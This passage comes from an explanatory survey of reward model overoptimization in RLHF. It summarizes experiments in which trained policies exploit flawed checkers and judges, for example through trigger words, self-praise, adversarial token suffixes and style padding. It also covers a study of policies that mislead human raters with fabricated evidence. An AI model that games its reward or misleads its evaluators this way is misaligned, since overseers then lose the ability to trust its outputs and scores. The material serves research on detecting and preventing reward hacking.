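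The developers of such a robot could easily miss the problem, because the reward model looks accurate and the success rate goes up. Luo and colleagues show that scores from the untrained policy can reveal it in advance. In a second task, stacking blocks, they predicted which of three arrangements would make the robot stack the wrong block more often. The rate of wrong-block stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two.

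### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of overoptimization in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored it.

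The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The β here is a fitted constant, unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how much the policy gains early on and β how quickly the gains wear off. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

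Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted much like ending the run early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

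These formulas don't cover reward models that guess everywhere. Gao and colleagues trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, found that their accuracy was close to chance, and left them out because they didn't fit the trend. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were also close to chance, and optimizing against them barely improved the gold score. The gold score rises and then falls when a proxy is accurate enough to be useful but makes errors that optimization can find.

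The process can be uneven for a single question, as with their prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had the highest proxy score of all, 0.95, and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model was fallible too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. But the experiment defines gold scores as the truth, so Gao and colleagues couldn't measure any harm from the gold model's own errors.

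### Why more optimization makes things worse

According to Gao and colleagues, independent noise in the scores makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, as in the example where half of a high score is real. They attribute the gold score's eventual fall mainly to distribution shift, as the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, where scores may no longer be related to quality.

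A held-out test set doesn't protect against selecting responses that are scored too high, because it usually comes from the same distribution as the training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a straight line predicts past outcomes almost perfectly, yet the option it ranks first is worth nothing. The past data come from a randomized experiment, and the result holds even if the line is fitted and tested on separate samples. The average error is tiny because the line predicts badly for very few of the options in the data, but the optimizer chooses one of those few.

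The earlier example with wide noise shows that the fall doesn't require new responses. The policy could write all of the noisy ones from the start, but they rarely had the top score until selection became strict. In both cases, accuracy is an average over common responses, while strong optimization depends on the scores of rare ones.

If the reward model overrates a common output, optimization lowers true reward from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies with the same largest overestimate, 0.9. The first overrates rare bad outputs. When the policy can change the probability of every output, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 as optimization gets stronger. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and even a restricted kind of optimization lowers true reward to 0.04 while raising the proxy reward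 to 0.87.

Training a second reward model on different data can help detect the gap between proxy and true reward. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized the policy against only the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. The method works for arbitrary errors because the second model is unlikely to make the same ones. An error that both halves of the data encourage, such as overrating confident answers, would raise both scores and go unnoticed.

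### What later measurements changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, quite accurately, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate therefore seems more general than the particular formula used to describe it.

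Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the true reward can't rise above its starting average by more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument for the data limit is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the model assumes that they reveal nothing about any others, whose expected quality is therefore just average. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, though the proxy reward may go on rising.

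Real reward models do generalize to new responses, so the formula needed an experimental test. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n selection reached its highest gold score. This peak grew in line with the square root of log M, which explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit about as well.

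In either case, extra data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4. The overall shape stayed the same even when random label errors reversed 34% of the preferences. Aouad and colleagues only selected from or reweighted fixed pools of responses. They didn't test whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule, and it can produce responses outside such a pool.

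### Rare, enormous errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is large when the policy moves much probability to very unlikely responses, which ought to limit the damage from wrong scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, so extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution.

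Suppose the probability that a response scores above x is 1/x³, for any x of at least 1. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000, and those responses average 1,500. A policy that writes them 1% of the time, and otherwise stays the same, raises its average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead writes responses that score above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of 150.

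If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while hardly changing. Its true quality hardly changes either, because nearly all of its responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The contrasting case is a light-tailed error, such as a normally distributed one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such an error is independent of quality, and quality is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

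Independence between error and quality is essential. In the example with wide noise, all the distributions are normal, yet quality falls to zero because the noise affects only some of the responses. Kwa and colleagues describe a similar case in which the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large, unbiased, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Under strict selection, mediocre responses with large positive errors dominate. Kwa and colleagues give the resulting quality as 0, the average, but it should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, because a slightly better response needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Quality stops growing at either value.

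They also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The scores that the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best ones were so improbable that writing them 1% of the time would have brought the KL divergence to 13 while raising the average score by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a practical danger for that model, although 16,000 responses are too few to show what happens once in a billion.

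If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that errors and quality are related, so the features that inflate a score also make a response worse.

The theorem also describes which policies would score well but doesn't show that training finds them. A policy would almost never sample a response with a probability of one in a billion, so it would almost never learn from it. With GRPO, no response in a group of 16 can have an advantage above 3.87, whether its score is 10 or 10 million. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 has no tail of extreme scores to exploit. A more realistic problem for these systems is fixed errors of ordinary size in responses that the policy already writes occasionally.

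### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine where such errors do the most harm in *Chasing the Tail*. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy assigns the same set of scores as a perfect reward model but gives some of them to the wrong responses. For a given KL penalty, every such proxy then leads to the same KL divergence, so any difference in outcome comes only from which responses received which scores.

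Their formula gives the true quality of the best policy for any such reshuffling. The table applies it to proxies that reverse the order of the worst half or the best half of the responses. The last column extends the formula to a proxy that separates the best half from the rest but ranks the responses within it arbitrarily. Before training, average quality is 0.50.

| KL penalty β | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Best half in arbitrary order |
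|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

One proxy reverses the order within the worst half of the responses, and the other reverses it within the best half. Both rank 75% of all pairs correctly. Reversing the worst half does little harm, because the policy soon stops writing those responses. Reversing the best half does more harm as the policy optimizes harder, until nearly all of the gain is gone.

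When the reward model ranks the best responses arbitrarily, true reward plateaus at 0.75. The reward model still steers the policy into the better half of responses, but its scores there don't distinguish good responses from excellent ones. True reward falls only if the top scores tend to rank worse responses above better ones, or if poor responses also score near the top, as in the example with wide noise.

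Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. They checked how often rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own preference between two responses. Agreement was 66% for pairs from a weak model but 40% for pairs from a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and two strong responses can easily satisfy the same criteria, so the lower figure doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than chance. Ties should slow the policy's training without pushing it toward worse responses.

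GPT-4.1 then refined the rubrics by comparing strong responses. With four pairs of strong responses from varied models, agreement rose to 48% on pairs from the stronger model and 70% on pairs from the weaker one. Policies trained with the refined rubrics won 39.7% of comparisons against a strong reference model on general prompts, up from 31.3% with the original rubrics. In longer runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained with the original rubrics peaked early and declined rapidly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training.

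These results fit the theory but don't isolate it, because the refined rubrics were better on both kinds of pair. Using four pairs from a single strong model gave slightly higher agreement on strong responses (49%) but a slightly worse policy. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the general win rates, although scores on a separate medical benchmark improved too, from 0.30 to 0.35.

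## Stylistic cues: when the only consistent signal is on the surface

A preference for longer responses pushes the policy in the same direction on almost every prompt, unlike an error on a single response. Where the reward model can't judge content, no consistent signal counteracts this preference, so even a very weak one can determine what the policy learns.

### How a small length bonus takes over

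Take the average of any feature f, such as length, under the best policy for a given KL penalty, and loosen the penalty slightly, so that 1/β grows. The average then changes at the rate

d(average of f) / d(1/β) = Cov(f, score)

where the covariance runs over the policy's own responses to the prompt. It is positive if responses with more of the feature tend to score above average. A neural network follows this rule only roughly, because a change to one response's probability also changes others.

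Suppose the score has three parts:

score = a · quality + b · length + noise

If the three parts are unrelated, the push on quality is a · Var(quality) and the push on length is b · Var(length). Where the reward model judges content well, a is large and quality rises quickly. Where it can't judge content, a is zero and quality gets no push, but the push on length is still b · Var(length), however small b is. A feature must vary to get any push, so a preference for emojis has no effect if the policy never uses them.

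GRPO makes the contrast larger. The table shows eight responses to a prompt, four correct and four incorrect, and both groups average 450 tokens. The reward model adds 0.01 points per 100 tokens. In the third column it also adds one point for a correct answer, while in the fourth its score doesn't depend on correctness.

| Length in tokens | Correct? | Advantage if the reward model judges content | Advantage if it doesn't |
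|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | +0.93 | −1.53 |
| 200 | No | −1.05 | −1.09 |
| 300 | No | −1.03 | −0.65 |
| 400 | Yes | +0.99 | −0.22 |
| 500 | No | −0.99 | +0.22 |
| 600 | Yes | +1.03 | +0.65 |
| 700 | Yes | +1.05 | +1.09 |
| 800 | No | −0.93 | +1.53 |

The length bonus is identical in both columns, but it pushes length about 22 times as hard in the last one. With no differences in content, the scores span only 0.07 points, and GRPO magnifies those small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so it would push length equally weakly in both cases.

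Real scores also contain arbitrary noise, which can be much larger than the bonus for length. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an answer one standard deviation longer than average gains only 0.1 points. The longer of two answers then wins 53% of the time, which a tester could easily mistake for guessing. In a single group of eight responses, length and score have a positive covariance only about 60% of the time. When 64 such groups are pooled, the covariance is positive about 98% of the time, because the noise averages out and the bonus remains.

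The same thing can happen on prompts that the reward model judges well, once the policy has learned to answer them. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that reward models often give nearly identical scores to all responses in a group, especially late in training, when the responses are more alike. If all eight answers are correct, even a reward model that recognizes correctness perfectly can't use it to rank them, and length is the only difference left.

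### Length and other known preferences

Length is the best-known example. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an early case from Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which the reward model had learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The policy trained against it wrote long, lower-quality responses. Thorough answers on such a site are plausibly both longer and more popular, so a reward model could predict votes quite well from length. Those predictions become unreliable when a policy adds length without substance.

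Other stylistic features can play the same role. Huang and colleagues list Markdown formatting, emojis and particular short phrases among the patterns that policies often exploit, and the hard split of RM-Bench shows how strongly some reward models favor richer style over correctness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and one altered to attract a high score. On average, the models preferred the good response in 68 to 84% of pairs. But in a category called hedge stripping, which presumably removes expressions of doubt, one model did so in only 21% of pairs and another in 40%. Training against either of these two models would therefore tend to reward a policy for sounding certain.

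### An arithmetic checker with known flaws

The covariance gives the direction of the first small step but doesn't determine where a long run ends, because it changes as the policy's responses change. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied whole runs in which the policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A correct checker could mark every answer, so they could measure the true reward exactly.

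They then gave the checker one flaw at a time. Some flaws flipped its verdict at random. Others depended on the response and caused either false negatives or false positives. For instance, one flawed checker rejected correct answers that contained a displayed LaTeX equation, and another accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", even if the arithmetic was wrong.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 problems per step and four responses to each. No problem appeared twice, so the policy couldn't memorize answers. The table gives the trained policies' percent accuracy on 500 new problems.

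| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed equation | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
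| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Egashira and colleagues call a run delayed if its true reward lags behind clean training but ends at a similar level. That label is too favorable for the OLMo run in which half of the correct answers were rejected, because the policy was still 13.5 points behind clean training when training stopped.

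With the "Certainly" flaw, the policy learned to open with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Soon the checker accepted almost everything, so nearly all groups had equal rewards and the policy had little left to learn from. The true reward stopped rising, but nothing pushed it down.

With the "python" flaw, the checker rewarded the word, but the policy also changed how it solved problems. It wrote Python-like code, which it had no way to run, and made up the output, so its arithmetic was bad. In one example, it arrived at about −33.05 when the right answer was 79.637. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, answers with code had been right far more often than answers without it.

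The plateau figures understate what the policy could solve. When Egashira and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0%, compared with 91.0% after clean training. It could still find nearly all the answers, but training no longer rewarded it for producing them reliably. Even its rise from 20.6% to 64.3% may not reflect much better arithmetic. The untrained model already solved 53.3% with less random sampling, so part of the gain could come from the policy becoming more consistent.

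The pattern held in repeat runs with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. It held only partly for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the flaw and learned as if the checker were correct. But when the checker accepted nearly correct answers, this model collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, whereas the base models had plateaued.

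### Does the trigger go with correct answers?

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a measure called conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage with the correct checker, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of responses containing trigger t

In a group of four with one correct response, the advantage is +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each incorrect one. A trigger that appears in the correct response and one incorrect response therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while one that appears only in incorrect responses has −0.58. A positive value means the trigger usually comes with better-than-average answers.

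They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, each appearing in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's responses. They illustrate the results with four of these triggers.

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct solutions |
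| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | To solve problems without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, whether common or rare. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse if common, but to fade away if rare. The rare triggers appeared in about one response in 20, so these runs provide little evidence about triggers that appear once in 10,000 responses.

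Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. Because true advantages average zero, this product equals the covariance between using the trigger and the true advantage. But the damage doesn't vary smoothly with the product across the four examples. "Let me verify" has a product of −0.008 and did almost no harm, while "reason step by" has −0.017 and destroyed the policy. Both triggers with positive products ended in between. The outcome seems to depend more on which of two competing effects takes hold first.

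The race arises because the flawed checker accepts any response that either solves the problem or contains the trigger. A response with the trigger always scores 1, so at the start the proxy reward favors every trigger, including the harmful ones. Using the trigger raises the expected score by 0.84 when the checker accepts only 16% of other responses, but by only 0.10 when it accepts 90%. The policy therefore gains little from the trigger if it learns to solve problems first, whereas if the trigger spreads first, nearly every response scores 1 and solving problems adds little reward. A trigger that starts out more common has a head start. If a trigger comes with correct answers, it doesn't have to spread first, because the policy can learn both together.

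This account also fits another experiment in which the "python" flaw worked only some of the time. When the checker accepted 80% of wrong answers containing the word, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. The Qwen run started to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. When the checker accepted 50%, the policy no longer exploited the flaw and learned almost normally. If the code-like answers are always wrong, they score 0.5 on average at this rate, while correct answers score 1 and therefore spread faster. Once more than half of the other responses are correct, a response containing "python" scores below average and training makes it less likely, which never happens when the flaw always works.

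### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

The untrained OLMo used "to the result" and "reason step by" almost equally often, so the two flawed checkers that accepted these phrases had similar error rates at the start. Yet one run ended with a true reward of 0.68 and the other with 0.02. Youden's J doesn't predict the outcome any better. The checker that accepted "reason step by" never rejected a correct answer and could initially have accepted at most about 15% of the wrong ones, so its J was at least 0.85 at the start. The checker that accepted a random half of the wrong answers had a J of 0.5, but OLMo reached 87.4% with it.

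One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at the start it rejected nearly everything and its J was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify the text. After a delay, both models improved at arithmetic. A checker whose accuracy is close to chance on the policy's current responses can still provide a good training signal if the policy can move to responses that the checker marks correctly.

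Egashira and colleagues give a third example, using the checker that accepted approximately correct answers, whether too high or too low. When they halved the accepted range to allow only overestimates or only underestimates, the checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but the trained policies did worse, especially OLMo. Their explanation is that one-sided tolerance pushes the policy systematically in the allowed direction, while two-sided tolerance favors neither.

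Some flaws are hard for a policy to exploit even when doing so would raise its reward. One checker accepted any response whose length fell within a set range. In most of these runs, the policy rarely exploited the flaw and its learning was only delayed, with the false-positive rate staying below 30%. The rate rose to around 50% when the range was wide, and the flaw also did more harm when the range lay around 300 tokens, the length that responses reached under clean training. A preference for longer answers with no upper limit should be much easier to exploit, because each added sentence would raise the reward, but these runs didn't test one.

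To predict the outcome, a developer would also need to know which feature triggers the errors, how often the policy produces it, and what else changes when the policy produces it more often.

### Rubric judges with a planted preference

Once a response is correct, adding "Certainly" can't raise its score from a checker that only accepts or rejects, but a judge that grades on a scale can keep rewarding style after the content is right. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting preferences in a judge.

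One copy of the language model Qwen3.5-27B graded responses against a rubric, and then a second copy checked them for one stylistic feature. Responses with the feature received an extra 0.5 points. The original grade was recorded separately as the clean reward. The judge has biases, so the clean reward isn't ground truth, but any gap between it and the total reward comes from the planted preference.

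They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions) and HealthBench (health questions), and planted four preferences on each in separate runs. The lexical preference rewarded particular words or phrases, such as "empower" and related words on VerInstruct and closings like "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. The tone preference rewarded good wishes and reassuring closings. The format preference rewarded a fixed three-part structure, and the self-praise preference rewarded statements about how good the response was.

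They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the total score had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses. That step depends on the thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations of them and reported the most frequent result. The odds ratio in the last column compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

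| Planted preference | Dataset | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Lexical | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Lexical | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Tone | VerInstruct | Never | Not reported |
| Format | HealthBench | Never | Not reported |

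Features associated with successful answers spread earlier, as in the arithmetic experiments. Wang and colleagues found the same order when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. With six data points, though, it is hard to separate the effect of the odds ratio from that of how common each feature was at the start. They suspect the policy never exploited the remaining two preferences because the preferred features were rare, and that it might have done so in longer runs.

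Four of the six exploited features had odds ratios below 1, so a poor association with success delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, rare triggers that went with wrong answers faded. The additive bonus explains the difference. The feature adds 0.5 points however good the policy gets, so responses that contain it score higher overall whenever they lose less than half a point of clean reward on average.

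After a feature took hold, it spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the lexical, tone and self-praise features in 95 to 100% of attempts but the three-part format in only 66%. On VerInstruct, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. The other features spread much faster.

The features that started spreading latest hurt performance the most. On the HealthBench benchmark, the score rose from 42.8 before training to 47.4 after training without a planted preference. It reached only 43.2 with the tone preference and 44.4 with the lexical one, and fell to 36.1 with self-praise. On a separate benchmark of instruction following, all three policies that had exploited a preference on VerInstruct ended below the untrained model's 31.7, and the one that praised itself scored lowest, at 23.7.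 A feature with a low odds ratio spreads slowly because it goes with worse answers, and for the same reason it hurts performance more once it has spread.

The damage did not show up in some evaluations. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model and two points above the policy trained without a planted preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored the same stylistic habits. These results come from one small policy and one judge, and the half-point bonus is large compared with most natural preferences, so they are better evidence of how a preference can take over than of how soon it would do so in practice.

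### Rephrasing the responses

In ordinary training, nobody plants the preference or records a separate clean reward, so it is hard to tell how much of a rising score comes from style. One approach is to rephrase the policy's responses and score them again. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of its reward gain.

The figure comes from *Reward Under Attack*, in which Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, using scores from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model. The score on the training problems rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never got past 3 to 4%.

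They then tested the policy on the 2025 competition. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641, a gain of 0.395. When the trained policy's solutions were rephrased in a way meant to leave the mathematics unchanged, they scored 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain.

The other 57% of the gain, which survived rephrasing, probably wasn't real improvement either, since the policy solved almost none of its training problems. It probably came from features that new wording doesn't remove, such as a more elaborate solution with more steps. Tiwari and colleagues describe the policy's output as complex but flawed. They don't report how much rephrasing lowers the same reward model's scores for the untrained model's solutions, so the 43% lacks a control. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger model from the same family by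 only 0.02 points on average, which suggests that the missing correction is small.

That small figure is a reason to be cautious about tests done before training. The larger Skywork model and a process reward model from the Qwen family barely changed their scores when solutions were rephrased or made more verbose. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that both had largely overcome the length and style biases of earlier reward models. But the same tests also revealed weak judgment of content. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, the larger Skywork model lowered its score by only 0.15 on average.

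A reward model can be insensitive to the small variations in style that testers try and still have a strong preference that optimization discovers. Tiwari and colleagues found one in the smaller Skywork model by searching for sequences of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added at the end. The best sequences consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and they raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. They also raised the average for solutions from the following year's competition from 0.31 to 0.92. The same search hardly affected the larger Skywork model and failed on the Qwen model, but a policy trained against the Qwen model still collapsed into producing a single empty opening sentence.

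### Raters who can't tell right from wrong

Reward models learn many of their preferences from people, who also rely on surface features when they can't check the content. Wen and colleagues measured how training a policy on such preferences affects human judgment. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the policy wrote programs, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to judge whether each one worked.

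For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests, because in a pilot study the raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Training barely improved correctness in any of the three cases. The table shows how the raters' judgments changed, in percent.

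| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The raters' accuracy on the reading task was already close to chance. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, they were wrong more than half the time. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since they used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

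Before training, the reading policy often undermined its wrong answers by contradicting itself or inventing irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued more consistently and made up evidence, including statistics, that raters found convincing. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the raters came up with, even when it failed more of the benchmark's full tests than before. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

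They presented this as an accidental effect of ordinary RLHF. Researchers who later reran the published code found that the setup was very unusual. The code had cut each passage to 482 tokens, so on most questions the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. As a result, the policy settled on one letter, which it chose about 98% of the time in the reruns. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

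The researchers repeated the reading experiment with the general reward setting, giving both the policy and the judge the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the proxy reward. Because they had also switched to a newer model with room for longer texts and asked it to reason before answering, they truncated the passages again to isolate the effect of showing them in full. With truncated passages, accuracy ended much lower, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The original team replied that truncation is common in training software and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it.

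The broad claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people therefore doesn't hold for the reading task, at least with the general reward. Nobody has repeated the programming experiment with corrected inputs, and the errors there were less severe. The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies still stands, because the reruns didn't include raters and found no fault with the original human measurements.

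The faulty setup is also an unusually clear case of a reward model that has to guess. Without the passage, the reward model could score arguments only on how they sounded, and the policy couldn't have found the right answer even if the reward had favored it. Training made the arguments more convincing, but accuracy stayed about the same. Once both models had the passage, the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, and accuracy rose by 23 points.

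## Collapse: when an error feeds on itself

Wen and colleagues' reading policy became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same. Other policies have done much worse, abandoning the task and writing the same useless output for almost every prompt. Sampling noise can also reduce a policy to a single response, and oversized updates can ruin a policy, as in the coin-flip run whose gradients exploded. Neither process favors bad responses over good ones. Collapse onto a bad output usually requires a feedback loop in which training rewards the output, the policy writes it more often, and training then rewards it more often.

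Suppose a policy writes a contentless response with probability p. The judge accepts that response with probability r and accepts the policy's real attempts with probability s. The calculation behind Rad and colleagues' equation then gives

dp/dt = η · (r − s) · p²(1 − p)²

before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under coin-flip rewards r equals s, so p only drifts. If r is larger, p rises on average, but slowly at first, because the policy rarely samples the response. Going from 1% to 2% takes more than seven times as long as going from 10% to 20%. A run can therefore look healthy for a long time and then fail quickly.

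A policy can earn more reward from contentless responses than from real attempts, even if the judge doesn't prefer a contentless response to a correct answer. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of wrong ones and 90% of contentless responses, so it is guessing between a correct answer and a contentless one. A policy that solves 30% of its problems would have only 34% of its attempts accepted, far below the 90% for contentless responses. Even a policy that solves 90% would have only 82% of its attempts accepted.

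Such a reward can't undo a complete collapse. If a group has seven contentless responses and one correct one, and the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero. If the judge rejects one of the seven, the correct response gets the same advantage as the six accepted contentless responses. A KL penalty pulls the policy back, but a weak penalty is not enough. With β = 0.01 and an acceptance gap of 0.5, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the contentless response by e⁵⁰ relative to the reference policy.

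### What the bad output must be like

The loop ends in collapse only if the policy can reach the bad output and produce it with little effort, the checker reliably accepts it, and producing it rules out a good answer. The "python" trigger in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs met all four conditions until they made the checker accept it only half the time. The "Certainly" trigger did not meet the last condition, because a policy can write that word and still do the sum.

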